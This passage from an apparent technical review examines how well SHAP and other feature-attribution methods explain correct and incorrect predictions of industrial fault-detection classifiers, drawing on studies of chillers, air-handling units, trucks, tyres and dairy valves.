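Duplicate inputs cause another problem, because conditional SHAP divides credit equally among inputs that carry exactly the same information. In the earlier example of a pump alarm, vibration contributed +3.2 and bearing temperature +1.9. If the plant adds a second accelerometer that always agrees with the first, each gets +1.6, and temperature becomes the top-ranked feature even though neither the pump nor its score has changed. Factories often have duplicate inputs, because they install spare sensors or because developers calculate several statistics from one vibration signal. Adding up the attributions of inputs that measure the same thing restores the original ranking in this example and takes almost no effort.

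Mohseni and colleagues checked this on malware detectors. They paired 20 inputs with exact copies, and the original inputs lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the 50% the theory predicts. Accuracy did not change. With another type of tree model, the losses were erratic and exceeded 80% for some groups of inputs. The researchers explain the difference by how each type of model chooses between identical inputs, which suggests that the models used the copies. The experiment is good evidence that duplicates share credit, but weaker evidence for the claim about inputs the model ignores, which rests on the proof.

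### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can rank inputs wrongly even when the software calculates them exactly and the inputs are independent.

Their argument depends on a definition of relevance. A set of inputs guarantees a prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it guarantees the prediction. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing the prediction never requires changing an irrelevant input.

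A small example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows the problem. It has two yes-or-no inputs, which could stand for a valve and a pressure reading:

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Valve open | 1 | 1 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 0.75. Suppose the valve is open and the pressure is high. The output is 1, and it would be 1 at any pressure, so only the valve is relevant. Revealing the valve first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Revealing the pressure first raises it to 1.25, and revealing the valve then lowers it to 1. The valve's two effects cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, while the pressure's is +0.25.

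Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant input can also have the largest Shapley value, in models with any number of inputs from four up. In their four-input example, the model outputs 1 only when exactly two of the first three inputs are on and the fourth is also on. When all four are on, the first three are enough to make the output 0, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet the fourth input's Shapley value is +0.17, while the other three have −0.12 each.

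One reply is that relevance and attribution are different things. A Shapley value describes how an input moves the expected output away from the average, and no one claimed that this would match a logical guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that researchers have presented Shapley values as a measure of influence, with the assurance that an input without influence gets zero. The reply seems right about the mathematics, since the Shapley value in the valve example is correct for the quantity its formula defines. But an engineer who wants to know which reading to recheck has good reason to prefer relevance, because correcting the valve reading, unlike correcting the pressure reading, could change this output.

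Another reply is that the examples are artificial. The first ones used only yes-or-no inputs, but Létoffé and colleagues have since constructed a model with continuous inputs and a continuous output that has the same defect. They also quote defenders of SHAP who cite its wide use and record in published discoveries, and they respond that popularity does not establish rigour. NeurIPS rejected the 2023 paper, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage readers to consult the public reviews. Other groups took the examples seriously enough to propose replacements for SHAP scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) lists some of them, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power.

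It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines two published decision trees, one that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. In 19.7% of the possible cases for the first tree and 16.8% for the second, some irrelevant input had a larger Shapley value than some relevant one. These percentages weight every possible combination of inputs equally, including combinations that may never occur. They also count any reversal in the ranking, however far down. In one of the cases described in detail, the top-ranked input was relevant and the reversal occurred below it. The percentages don't show how often the top-ranked input is irrelevant.

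Létoffé and colleagues attribute the fault to the quantity that SHAP divides among the inputs, and they keep the Shapley formula. Their alternative, nuSHAP, gives a set of inputs the value 1 if those inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the example above, the valve would get all the credit. They compared the top five inputs under SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small data set about iris flowers, between 0.05 and 0.70 for the other tabular data sets, and about zero for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smallest data sets but fair for the larger ones. None of the data sets comes from a factory. Like SHAP, nuSHAP does not use the true label.

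### Agreement and disagreement between methods

In their Tennessee Eastman study, Gravanis and colleagues averaged each input's attribution over the first 100 samples after a fault began and put SHAP and integrated gradients on a common scale. Their scores for two faults that the network recognised almost without error let us judge how much the differences between the methods would matter to an engineer.

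For fault 11, in the reactor's cooling water, SHAP gave 5.7 to reactor temperature and 4.0 to the flow of cooling water, while integrated gradients gave them 4.3 and 5.0 respectively. Nearly all the other variables scored close to zero. The difference in order hardly matters, because an engineer using either method would check the reactor's cooling system.

Fault 8 is in the composition of a feed stream. SHAP gave 5.0 to the work done by the compressor and 1.6 to the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, while integrated gradients gave them −0.2 and 6.4. The choice of method would determine which part of the plant the engineer visited first, and the fault began in neither part. The inputs also include the amounts of substances A, B and C entering the reactor, which are much closer to the fault, but both methods gave all three scores below 0.5. The attributions are not necessarily wrong,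 since the network may well have identified the fault from its effects elsewhere in the plant.

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative for fault 8 because the variables it ranked highest had deviated further from normal. They reason that deviations should be largest near the source, since the control system absorbs them further away. If so, an engineer could get the same information without SHAP by ranking the variables by their deviation, as in the simulation with two bad sensors.

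Even where the methods agreed, they often did not identify a cause. Gravanis and colleagues list seven faults that affect the reactor directly, including a sticking valve, a change in the temperature of a feed and a change in heat transfer. The same three variables, all related to the reactor's temperature and cooling, were prominent for these faults in general. Someone who saw them at the top of a chart would know to go to the reactor but not what to repair. The attributions were more specific when a supply failed. When feed A was lost, both methods highlighted the valve that controls it.

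Agreement between attribution methods does not confirm that they are right, because methods that share assumptions can also share errors. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with measured effects, using a small language model and two classifiers that judged from the model's internal activity whether a film review was positive. They computed attributions for 116 features of that activity, then changed each feature directly and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. For the more complex classifier, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and they did not reliably predict the direction. Part of this gap may come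 from the design, because the attributions explained the classifier while the measurements concerned the language model.

Another result from the same study may bear on missed faults. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 pairs of sentences, either adding a clause that expressed an opinion or deleting the one word that did, and tested whether attributions could pick out the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, none of which stands out.

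A false alarm often resembles an addition, because something in the readings looks like a fault, while a miss can resemble a deletion, because evidence of the fault is missing. This is only an analogy, since film reviews are very different from pumps, but the formulas support it. Suppose a bearing is damaged and its accelerometer has come unplugged, so the software records the average vibration. If the baseline is also the average readings, integrated gradients gives vibration exactly zero, and so does SHAP for any model that simply adds up its inputs, so the sensor responsible for the miss would not appear on the chart.

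For an alarm, a dominant feature is a reasonable place to look first, especially if a single sensor is likely to be at fault and the engineer treats closely related sensors as a group. It isn't a diagnosis, and the next step needs information the classifier did not have. With the readings (*f*, *f*, 0), an engineer could check sensor 3 with a handheld instrument. If the instrument also shows the average, sensor 3 is healthy and the other two need checking. If it shows *f*, sensor 3 is stuck. Checking sensor 1 first would distinguish these two cases equally well.

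## Comparisons of attributions on correct and incorrect predictions

Operators could spend less time checking sensors by hand if the pattern of attributions showed which alarms to doubt. A single false alarm can have exactly the same attributions as a true one, but false alarms as a group might still differ from true ones. If most of them rested on one feature, for example, an operator could learn to distrust any chart with one long bar. The studies that directly compare true and false positives cover credit-card fraud, news articles and online comments rather than industrial data, so their numbers may not apply to machines.

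### Size and concentration

The total size of an explanation is the sum of its attributions, ignoring their signs. Its concentration is the share of that total that belongs to the three largest:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{M}|\phi_i| \qquad\qquad C=\frac{|\phi_{(1)}|+|\phi_{(2)}|+|\phi_{(3)}|}{A}$$

Here φ₍₁₎ is the attribution with the largest absolute value, φ₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. The pump alarm from the earlier example had attributions of +3.2, +1.9, −0.3 and −0.1, so its size is 5.5 and its concentration is 98%. With only four inputs, the top three always account for at least 75% of the total, so the dominant feature's share, 58% for this alarm, is more informative.

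The missed pump had attributions of +2.8, +0.5, −0.6 and −1.0. Their total size is 4.9, and the dominant feature accounts for 57% of it. By these measures the alarm and the miss look almost the same, although the classifier gave a fault probability of 0.67 for the alarm and 0.09 for the miss. Size includes evidence both for and against a fault, so a large size does not mean that the classifier was confident.

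### Fraud, news and online comments

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* (2026) compares concentration in a setting where most alerts are false. The study trained four classifiers on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent, and set each threshold so that at most 1% of legitimate transactions in the validation data would raise an alert. On new data, the classifiers caught 79% to 83% of the frauds, but even the most precise was right in only 19% of its alerts, not much better than the 15% in the pump example. On average, the top three features accounted for about 54% of the total attribution for true positives and 55% for false positives, and the two groups overlapped substantially.

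This is good evidence against sorting alerts by concentration, at least for this kind of data. Other uses of attributions may still work. Concentration ignores which features are in the top three, so two alerts can both score 55% with different top features.

Some alerts counted as false may also be real cases that nobody confirmed. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026), the best detectors flagged 41 trading days in 2024, of which a regulator had identified 10 as manipulated. The paper treats the resulting precision of 24% as a minimum, since the other 31 days may include manipulation that went unnoticed. Counting real cases as false positives makes false and true positives look more alike than they are. A factory has the same problem if its inspectors overlook early damage.

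Whether false positives have larger attributions than true positives depends on the model. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used SHAP on two language models that classify sentences from news articles as biased or neutral, and measured size as the average absolute attribution per word. In bias-detector, false positives had larger attributions than true positives, with an average of 0.0354 and a confidence of 0.80. In DA-RoBERTa, false positives had smaller attributions, with an average of 0.0215 and a confidence of 0.67.

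Ghosh concludes that bias-detector had stronger internal evidence for its false positives than for its correct detections. But many of the words with the largest attributions in those false positives, such as "said" and "Tuesday", pushed the score away from "biased", so part of the extra size was evidence against the prediction. An average per word also tends to be higher in short sentences, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison includes only 37 false positives from bias-detector and 12 from DA-RoBERTa. A rule based on size would probably need testing on each model separately, since the two gave different results on the same task and data.

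*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) supports distrusting a single dominant feature. Dhara and Sheth's classifier for toxic online comments made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 test comments. In the examples they examined, false positives depended on one trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term, while true positives were supported by several words together. Attributions for the false negatives were weak and spread out.

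However, Dhara and Sheth picked these examples by hand and did not measure how concentrated the attributions were across all the errors. They also describe a correctly flagged insult in which a few words drove the prediction, which is hard to distinguish from the supposed pattern of a false positive. The pattern also depends on the attribution method, since SHAP gave them a few large values where integrated gradients spread the credit over more words. An operator who learned to recognize a suspicious chart under SHAP would have to relearn this if the method changed.

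### Why errors have no common signature

These results conflict, as one would expect if classifiers make errors for many different reasons. A loose accelerometer affects one reading, so the false alarm it causes will probably have one dominant feature. A switch to a new product can change dozens of readings, and the resulting false alarm may have no dominant feature. True alarms also vary. In the simulated chemical plant, the attribution for the loss of a feed went mainly to one valve, whereas the attribution for a bearing that both vibrates and overheats is divided between two sensors.

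Attributions can also differ between errors made by the same industrial classifier. Saleh, Konyar and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention*, built a network that detects air bubbles in laser images of tyres from a Pirelli factory with about 96% accuracy. The SHAP map highlighted the real bubble in one missed case, speckle noise in another, and a spot that resembled a bubble in a false alarm. Three images can't show how common each pattern is, but the first shows that the network can miss a bubble even when the SHAP map highlights it.

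Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to recognise a faulty cooling fan or an unstable power supply from the electrical current of a small computer on a test platform. The average level of the current was usually the most influential part of the signal, and drops in its SHAP value coincided with wrong predictions. But they calculated the SHAP values for the true class, which an operator does not know. The link between drops and errors is also nearly true by definition, because a low attribution for the most important input usually means a low score for the true class, which is what makes the prediction wrong.

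Their more practical finding is that many errors occurred where the current levels of normal operation and a faulty fan overlap, roughly between 0.680 and 0.700 on their scale. An operator could recognise this range from the current reading, without an attribution. The analysis was more useful to the developers because it led them to give the network a longer stretch of signal, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

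### Distrusting alarms with one dominant feature

In the pump example, the rule "one feature dominates, so distrust the alarm" would not improve precision if concentration is about the same for true and false alarms, as in the fraud study. The operators receive 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. With a cutoff that half of the false alarms exceed, they would dismiss about 248 false alarms and about 45 true ones. The precision of the remaining alarms would still be 15%, the same as if the operators had dismissed half of all alarms at random.

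If Dhara and Sheth's pattern holds to some extent, and one feature dominates 60% of the false alarms but only 40% of the true ones, the rule would remove 297 false alarms and raise precision to 21%. It would also dismiss the alarms on 36 failing pumps, in addition to the 10 failing pumps that the classifier missed. Few plants would accept that. A plant with enough confirmed alarms could calculate these percentages from its own records before adopting the rule.

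A dominant feature can make an alarm easier to check, because one measurement may be enough to show that the alarm is false. When five readings contribute equally, checking one of them is not enough. Operators therefore have a reason to check alarms with one dominant feature first, but not to dismiss them.

### Training a second model to catch errors

A second model that predicts the classifier's errors can use the whole pattern of attributions, including which features they belong to. The main alternative is the classifier's own confidence, which requires no extra computation. The attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's score and the baseline, so they partly repeat the information in its confidence. The second model can improve on confidence only by using how that difference is divided among the features.

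*X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on spam and phishing messages. X-MAP groups the most important words and other features into ten topics and calculates how much each topic contributes, on average, to correct spam predictions. It then measures how far the topic profile of a new spam prediction is from that average. Predictions that a message is legitimate have their own average profile. For a logistic regression classifier on text messages, the mean distance was 0.21 for true positives and 0.55 for false positives, where 0 means identical profiles. So the pattern of features differed between the groups, which a comparison of concentration alone might have missed.

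The usual measure for such a filter is AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A useless filter scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the logistic regression's spam predictions, the best version of X-MAP scored 0.976, higher than the filters based on confidence. To catch 95% of the false positives, it would also have rejected 9% of the true positives.

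Confidence alone did better than X-MAP on the spam predictions of the other two classifiers, with 0.973 against 0.957 for a support vector machine and 0.982 against 0.948 for naive Bayes. It also did better on all three classifiers' predictions that a message was legitimate, which include the missed spam. These comparisons give X-MAP an advantage, because each uses the best of its eight versions. X-MAP's one clear gain may not transfer to sensor data, because a pump with five sensors offers far less variety than messages with some 10,000 possible features.

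Zhang and colleagues also applied X-MAP after a confidence filter, to restore correct predictions that the filter had rejected. With logistic regression, it restored 94% of them and let through 15% of the errors that the filter had caught. With naive Bayes, the same version restored 95% but let through 76% of the errors. A less strict confidence filter would also restore correct predictions and let through errors, so these figures don't show that X-MAP is worth adding.

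An average difference between wrong and correct predictions is not enough to make a useful error filter. *ShiftGuard* (2026) shows this for a photograph classifier, using a signal other than attribution. It added to measures of confidence the distance between an image's internal features and the centre of the class that the network had predicted. This distance averaged 0.71 for wrong predictions and 0.56 for correct ones, but combining it with confidence made error detection worse than using confidence alone.

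The closest industrial work maps where a model is unreliable instead of filtering single alarms. In *Trust, but Verify*, Mählkvist, Netzell and colleagues (2026) studied 1,082 production records of ceramic heating elements made by the Swedish company Kanthal. Their classifier uses 43 process variables to predict whether the final quality check result will be above the median. They arranged the records on a two-dimensional map that placed similar production conditions close together, and trained a second model to estimate quantities such as SHAP values, class probabilities and errors at each point. The map had a stable region where predictions were accurate and a transitional region where they were more ambiguous.

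An engineer could use such a map to decide which production conditions need extra inspection. But Mählkvist and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms the map would remove, or whether it would do better than the class probability. A plant could find out by comparing two filters on confirmed alarms from a later period, one that uses only the probability and one that also uses the attributions.

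### Monitoring attributions without labels

Developers can also compare attributions from recent predictions with those from a reference period, usually the training data. This requires no labels.

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial service that compares the ranking of features. If *a*(*f*) is the attribution of feature *f* in the training data, *f*ᵢ is the feature at rank *i* in training, and *f*′ᵢ is the feature at rank *i* in the recent data, the score is

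$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

An unchanged ranking scores 1, and the service alerts the developers when the score falls below 0.9. Suppose the training attributions of a pump model are 0.50 for vibration, 0.30 for temperature, 0.15 for current and 0.05 for flow. If temperature and vibration swap places, the score is 0.906 and there is no alert, even though the dominant feature has changed. If vibration falls to third, behind temperature and current, the score is 0.848 and there is an alert. The formula uses only the order of the features in the recent data, so doubling every recent attribution would not change the score.

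*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses a more sensitive test. It trains a second classifier to distinguish predictions on the training data from predictions on recent data, using only their attributions. The test detects a shift if this classifier does better than chance, and the classifier's most important features then suggest what changed.

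Both methods compare collections of predictions, so neither can identify a particular prediction as wrong. Suppose vibration was the dominant feature in 600 of 1,000 alarms last year and in 750 of 1,000 this year. Chance would hardly ever produce a difference this large. But about 600 of this year's 750 would have been expected anyway, so a given one has only about a 20% chance of belonging to the excess. The excess alarms may not be false either, since ageing pumps would produce more true vibration alarms. Somebody still has to inspect some pumps to distinguish worn bearings from loose accelerometers, and those inspections also provide the labels for loss attribution.

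Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, tried to make a similar distinction with simulated data from a steel-rolling mill. Standard anomaly detectors trained on the mill's main product flagged new products as well as a bearing failure. The researchers instead retrained a classifier after each change in the data and plotted its SHAP values in batches of 50 readings. During the failure, the median SHAP values for motor current and torque at the affected rolling stand dropped clearly below their levels for the new products. A plant expert had already identified current and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear.

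An automatic change detector applied to the medians found the changes at the failing stand but also reported torque changes at two other stands, which were probably false positives. The team therefore leaves the decision to an expert, who also looks at the raw signals and the repair history. The experiment included only one failure, and the retraining step uses labelled readings. A mill with those labels could detect this failure without SHAP by counting anomalies, since about 77% of the readings during the failure were anomalous, compared with 6% to 13% for the new products.

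## Case reports: what engineers learned from explained errors

Case reports can sometimes show why a particular alarm was wrong, which averages over many predictions can't, because someone has examined one error, or a handful, and drawn a conclusion. A complete report would state who read the explanation, which feature dominated it, what the reader concluded, and whether anyone checked that conclusion against the machine, but hardly any published case includes all of this.

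The cases differ mainly in what caused the error. The dominant feature helped most when a sensor was broken, although it did not always identify which one. In one case, it led developers to discover that their model's input covered too little of the signal. When the machine was running in an unusual but legitimate way, the dominant feature was not enough to explain the error without a schedule or production plan. When the labels or records were wrong, it gave a clue that only someone who knew how the data had been produced could interpret.

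### Broken sensors

*Explainable AI for Chiller Fault-Detection Systems* (2021) is the study closest to the question. It concerns a building in Singapore with six chillers, which cool water for air conditioning. According to a summary by Meas, Machlev and colleagues in *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* (2022), the study used LIME to explain a tree-based classifier's output for early-stage faults, sensor faults and false positives. They report that this reduced the time spent on manual fault detection, helped trace problems to their sources and improved maintenance planning. But the summary doesn't include a figure for the time saved or identify the dominant feature in any false positive, so an engineer could not learn from it what to look for in the next one.

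*Explainable Incipient Fault Detection Systems for Photovoltaic Panels* (Sairam, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) shares an author with the later chiller study. It also combines a tree-based classifier with LIME, but it removes false alarms with a physical model instead of LIME. The model calculates how much power a healthy panel should produce at the current sunlight and temperature, and the system compares the deviation from that figure with the classifier's prediction. LIME runs only if the deviation is large enough, to show technicians which variables and thresholds led to the prediction. This seems sensible, because the physical model contains knowledge of how a healthy panel behaves, which an attribution does not add.

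Meas and colleagues' own study gives much more detail. They trained a classifier on data from an Estonian shopping mall's air-handling unit, which heats, cools and circulates air. An engineer had labelled the data with five types of fault, one of them a malfunction of the supply fan's pressure sensor. In the example they explain, the pressure reading had fallen from 44.5 to 3.6 pascals and the fan speed from 75% to 30%. The explanation attributed 68% of the fault probability to the low fan speed and only 13% to the pressure.

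One of the seven heating and ventilation engineers who reviewed the explanations objected that pressure should have received more weight than speed. This seems right, because the control system uses the pressure reading to set the fan speed, so the low speed was probably a consequence of the bad sensor. Someone who followed the dominant feature would have checked the fan first. This resembles smearing, except that the healthy variable, fan speed, really had changed.

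*Explainable AI based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for Air Handling Units* (Belikov, Meas and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same mall, shows how fragile the ranking was. Its inputs included return-fan speed, which received an attribution of 8.35 for the same type of sensor fault, compared with 3.97 for the pressure sensor and 0.04 for supply-fan speed. The two models differed in other ways too, but the most likely reason for the change is that both fans slowed to 30% together, so the classifier could use either speed equally well. The paper nevertheless calls the pressure sensor the main contributing feature, and a certified engineer confirmed the most important features as correct, so expert approval of this kind is evidently not a strict test. Belikov and colleagues add that a simple check on the sensor's normal range would catch such a fault without machine learning.

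The clearest success comes from a Scania truck in the field. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to reproduce normal sensor signals and raised an alarm when it reproduced them badly. Their software then selects the signals with the largest errors and constructs a counterfactual, a version of the readings altered until the alarm would stop. Like an attribution, a counterfactual directs attention to particular inputs, though it is a different kind of explanation.

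For one alarm, the software selected signal 7 out of 11. The signal had gone flat, although in normal operation its correlation with signal 8 was 0.99. The counterfactuals for this type of anomaly restored the correlation to 0.93. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the sensor was broken, which the correlations support, but they don't report that anyone examined it. A plot of all 11 signals would also have shown the flat line, so the software saved little work here, though it would save more on a machine with hundreds of signals.

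The mall and truck studies both treat a broken sensor as something the classifier should detect, so they count these alarms as correct. An operator who wants to know whether the fan or the truck needs repair could consider the same alarms false.

### How engineers rated the explanations

The seven engineers in the mall study rated three displays for two of the faults. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 5, of how strongly they agreed that each display explained the fault.

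| Display | Faulty pressure sensor | Leaking heating valve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart for one moment | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| SHAP chart over a period | 2.71 | 2.28 |
| Sensor readings over a period, with attributions | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The display at the bottom of the table, which Meas and colleagues designed, did best for both faults. It plots several hours of readings and notes each input's percentage contribution. It includes the inputs with high SHAP values and those that experts had linked to the fault in advance. The engineers may therefore have liked the readings, or the experts' selection, more than the attributions, and no display showed the readings alone for comparison. The same engineers had also told the researchers beforehand what they wanted from a display, and they saw this one last.

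The engineers disagreed sharply about the explanation for the faulty sensor, which ranked the broken sensor second. The average rating was 3.71 and the median was 5, which is possible with seven ratings only if four engineers gave a 5 and the other three averaged 2. For the leaking valve, the reported figures imply that nobody gave less than 3. The ratings alone don't show whether the broken sensor's ranking caused the disagreement.

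Meas and colleagues showed the engineers only real faults, and none of the classifier's 25 errors on the test data. High ratings therefore show that the engineers found explanations of correct alarms convincing, but an explanation of a false alarm might have convinced them just as well.

One engineer's comment on the leaking valve is more informative than the scores. The dominant feature, contributing 50%, was a rise in air temperature across the heating coil while the valve was supposed to be closed. The engineer considered the explanation sufficient but still doubted the diagnosis, because the rise could have a harmless cause. If the two temperature sensors were not directly before and after the coil, the air might have picked up the heat in the long ducts between them. Inspecting the ducts could have settled this, but the study reports no such check.

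### Unusual but legitimate operation

The same engineer was unsure about the fan alarm and wanted to see the previous day's readings, in case the building's schedule had slowed the fan. Either a scheduled slowdown or a bad pressure sensor could make low fan speed the dominant feature. The attribution can't show which one occurred, because the schedule isn't among the inputs.

*XAI-Based Fault Detection, Diagnosis and Monitoring Method for Air Handling Units* (Meas, 2022) is the master's thesis behind the mall study. It identifies brief changes between operating states as a cause of false alarms and describes explanations as a way to lessen the impact of such alarms. The study could hardly test this, because before training the researchers removed all readings from the first hour of operation, when a unit is most likely to be changing state.

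The data also come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when changing occupancy rules put unusual loads on the mall's ventilation. Meas and colleagues warn that faults may therefore have been more frequent than usual. An unusually empty building could have triggered some of the alarms, but the researchers do not examine this.

In the steel mill described earlier, where new products set off the detectors, SHAP values helped only once the researchers had both labelled readings and an expert to interpret the results. When new products cause the error, the dominant feature is therefore useful mainly as a prompt to check other records. The mall engineers similarly asked for a fault-free sample for comparison, a longer history, and a count of how often the fault had occurred before. A display could provide all three without calculating attributions.

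### Missing context

Jutte and Odyurt's network detects a faulty fan from a small computer's electrical current. They used an explanation to repair the model and tested the repair, which is rare. A separate attribution for every reading would have been hard to interpret, so they split the signal into five components that a person can name: its average levels, its peaks, its slow fluctuations, its fast fluctuations, and the scale of those fluctuations. They calculated a SHAP value for each component.

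The levels dominated the SHAP attributions, and many errors occurred where the levels of normal operation overlap with those of a faulty fan. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer stretch of signal would more often contain several levels and so be less ambiguous. They lengthened the input from 100 readings to 200 and then 400, and accuracy rose at each step. The SHAP values for the levels also became more consistent, as expected if the ambiguity had decreased.

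This is the strongest of the cases, because the researchers made a prediction from the explanation and then tested it. But the test data came from six recordings, covering 3 of the platform's 24 scenarios, and successive stretches of signal overlapped heavily, so they don't count as independent trials. More importantly, the result shows that a longer input helped, but not that SHAP was needed to discover this, since developers often try several input lengths anyway. Jutte and Odyurt answer that an explanation gives the developer a reason for the change, which a blind search over settings does not. That is an advantage if the reason is right, but a longer input might have helped for other reasons.

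*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) checks attributions more directly. It divides the force curve of a manufacturing process into four phases, ranks them by their Shapley values, and then trains a new model on curves with one phase modified. If that phase was important, the new model should perform worse. This tests whether the classifier needs the phase, but not whether the phase caused a particular error.

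### Problems with labels and records

The Scania truck study by Dimidov and colleagues is the hardest case because the model made so many errors and the explanations are very general. Of the 3,052 test trucks that the model put in the most urgent class, 51 belonged there, 73 had a component nearing failure but belonged in a less urgent class, and 2,928 were healthy. The dominant feature in the combined SHAP plots was the recorded time step, a measure of how long the truck had been in the study.

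Dimidov and colleagues report that low to medium values of this feature strongly increased the predicted probability of imminent failure. If the feature described wear, high values should increase it instead. There could be a mechanical reason, since some components have manufacturing defects and fail early, and those that survive for a long time may be sturdier.

The false positives may also come from how the data were recorded. The model receives only the last reading from each truck. Suppose that in the training data a failing truck's record usually stops at the repair, while a healthy truck's record continues to the end of the study. A short record would then be a sign of failure. If the records in the test data stop at other times, many healthy trucks will have short records too, and the model will flag them.

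The published confusion matrices make it possible to look for signs of this:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy trucks that the model put in the most urgent class | 14% | 62% | 60% |
| Failing trucks whose last reading truly belonged in the most urgent class | 88% | 56% | 42% |

The bottom row does not depend on the model. Records of failing trucks nearly always ended shortly before the failure in the training data, but often ended earlier in the other two sets. So the records do seem to have different end points, and the share of false alarms differs as this explanation predicts. The end points probably don't explain the whole difference, though. The model classified all 262 training trucks in the three intermediate classes correctly but only 1 of 82 in the test data, so it had also memorised much of its training set.

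Dimidov and colleagues do not test what the time step represents, though their data would allow it. If the recording explanation is right, the 2,928 healthy trucks that the model flagged should have shorter records than the 1,756 it passed, and cutting the training records at random times should reduce the number of false alarms.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) calls explanations of a whole model useless for interpreting a specific failure, and recommends explanations of single cases for maintenance workers. It reports that simple rules correctly identified the cause of the alarm in three failures, including an air leak, which one rule traced to a valve in the compressor module. All three were real failures, so the study gives no evidence about explanations of wrong predictions. A developer can still use the combined plot in the Scania case, because it shows that the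 time step's effect runs in a suspicious direction.

In *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) studied a rotary valve at a dairy pilot plant. They had no accepted measure of wear for such a valve, so they labelled a record anomalous if its overall vibration was 0.5 mm/s or less, reasoning that a running rotor vibrates steadily and a weak signal is therefore abnormal. This rule made 45% of the 1,287 records anomalous. The labels were a problem because overall vibration was also one of the inputs, so the classifiers only had to learn the threshold. The best model classified all 258 test records correctly, and overall vibration dominated its explanations. Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from how they made the labels.

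The rule may even treat a sign of wear as normal. The old valve, which the plant was about to replace, vibrated more than the new one. Clustering methods, which don't use labels, flagged rare records with strong vibration, and their results were unrelated to the labels. Under the rule, a badly worn valve that shook violently would be classified as normal. The explanation would attribute this prediction to strong vibration, and the prediction would be scored as correct.

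In both the truck and dairy studies, engineers could learn more from the direction of the dominant feature's effect than from which feature it was. Time in service and vibration are both plausible signs of wear, so a bar chart of feature importance would look reassuring. An engineer would become suspicious only on seeing that a short time in service or weak vibration pushed the prediction towards a fault.

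The dairy study also shows that a feature ranking can depend on how the sensor is installed. Vibration along one axis ranked second, and Mhapsekar and colleagues trace this to how they mounted the sensor. They report that information from the monitoring system has already supported keeping a valve in service a few months past its annual replacement date. Nobody had inspected the valves to measure their wear, so the plant could not check the labels against measured wear.

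### Explained misses

Explanations of false negatives are very rare. The mall and field-truck systems explain only alarms. Srinivasan and colleagues' detector missed 171 anomalous stretches of signal from the truck and 1,088 from a pump test rig, and none of these was explained. In Dimidov and colleagues' test data, the model classified 14 failing trucks as healthy, including 8 of the 60 in the most urgent condition. The researchers don't explain any of these 14 errors individually. One of the dairy classifiers missed a single record, which also went unexplained.

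The explained false negatives come from studies in which developers reviewed errors with the true labels in front of them. Some of the errors that Jutte and Odyurt studied were faulty fans that the network classified as normal. In the tyre study by Saleh and colleagues, the network missed two air bubbles. These errors call for different remedies. The fan classifier needed more signal. The tyre network might need only a lower threshold where the SHAP map highlighted the real bubble, but probably needed better images or more training examples where the map highlighted noise.

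### Chosen examples, hindsight and no comparison group

Researchers tend to publish the cases that make sense. Srinivasan and colleagues generated explanations for 1,573 false alarms on the pump test rig, but the two examples they discuss are both real anomalies. The software found a change to the readings that would stop the alarm for 67.9% of the false alarms and 67.6% of the true ones, so an operator could not have told them apart by whether the software found such a change.

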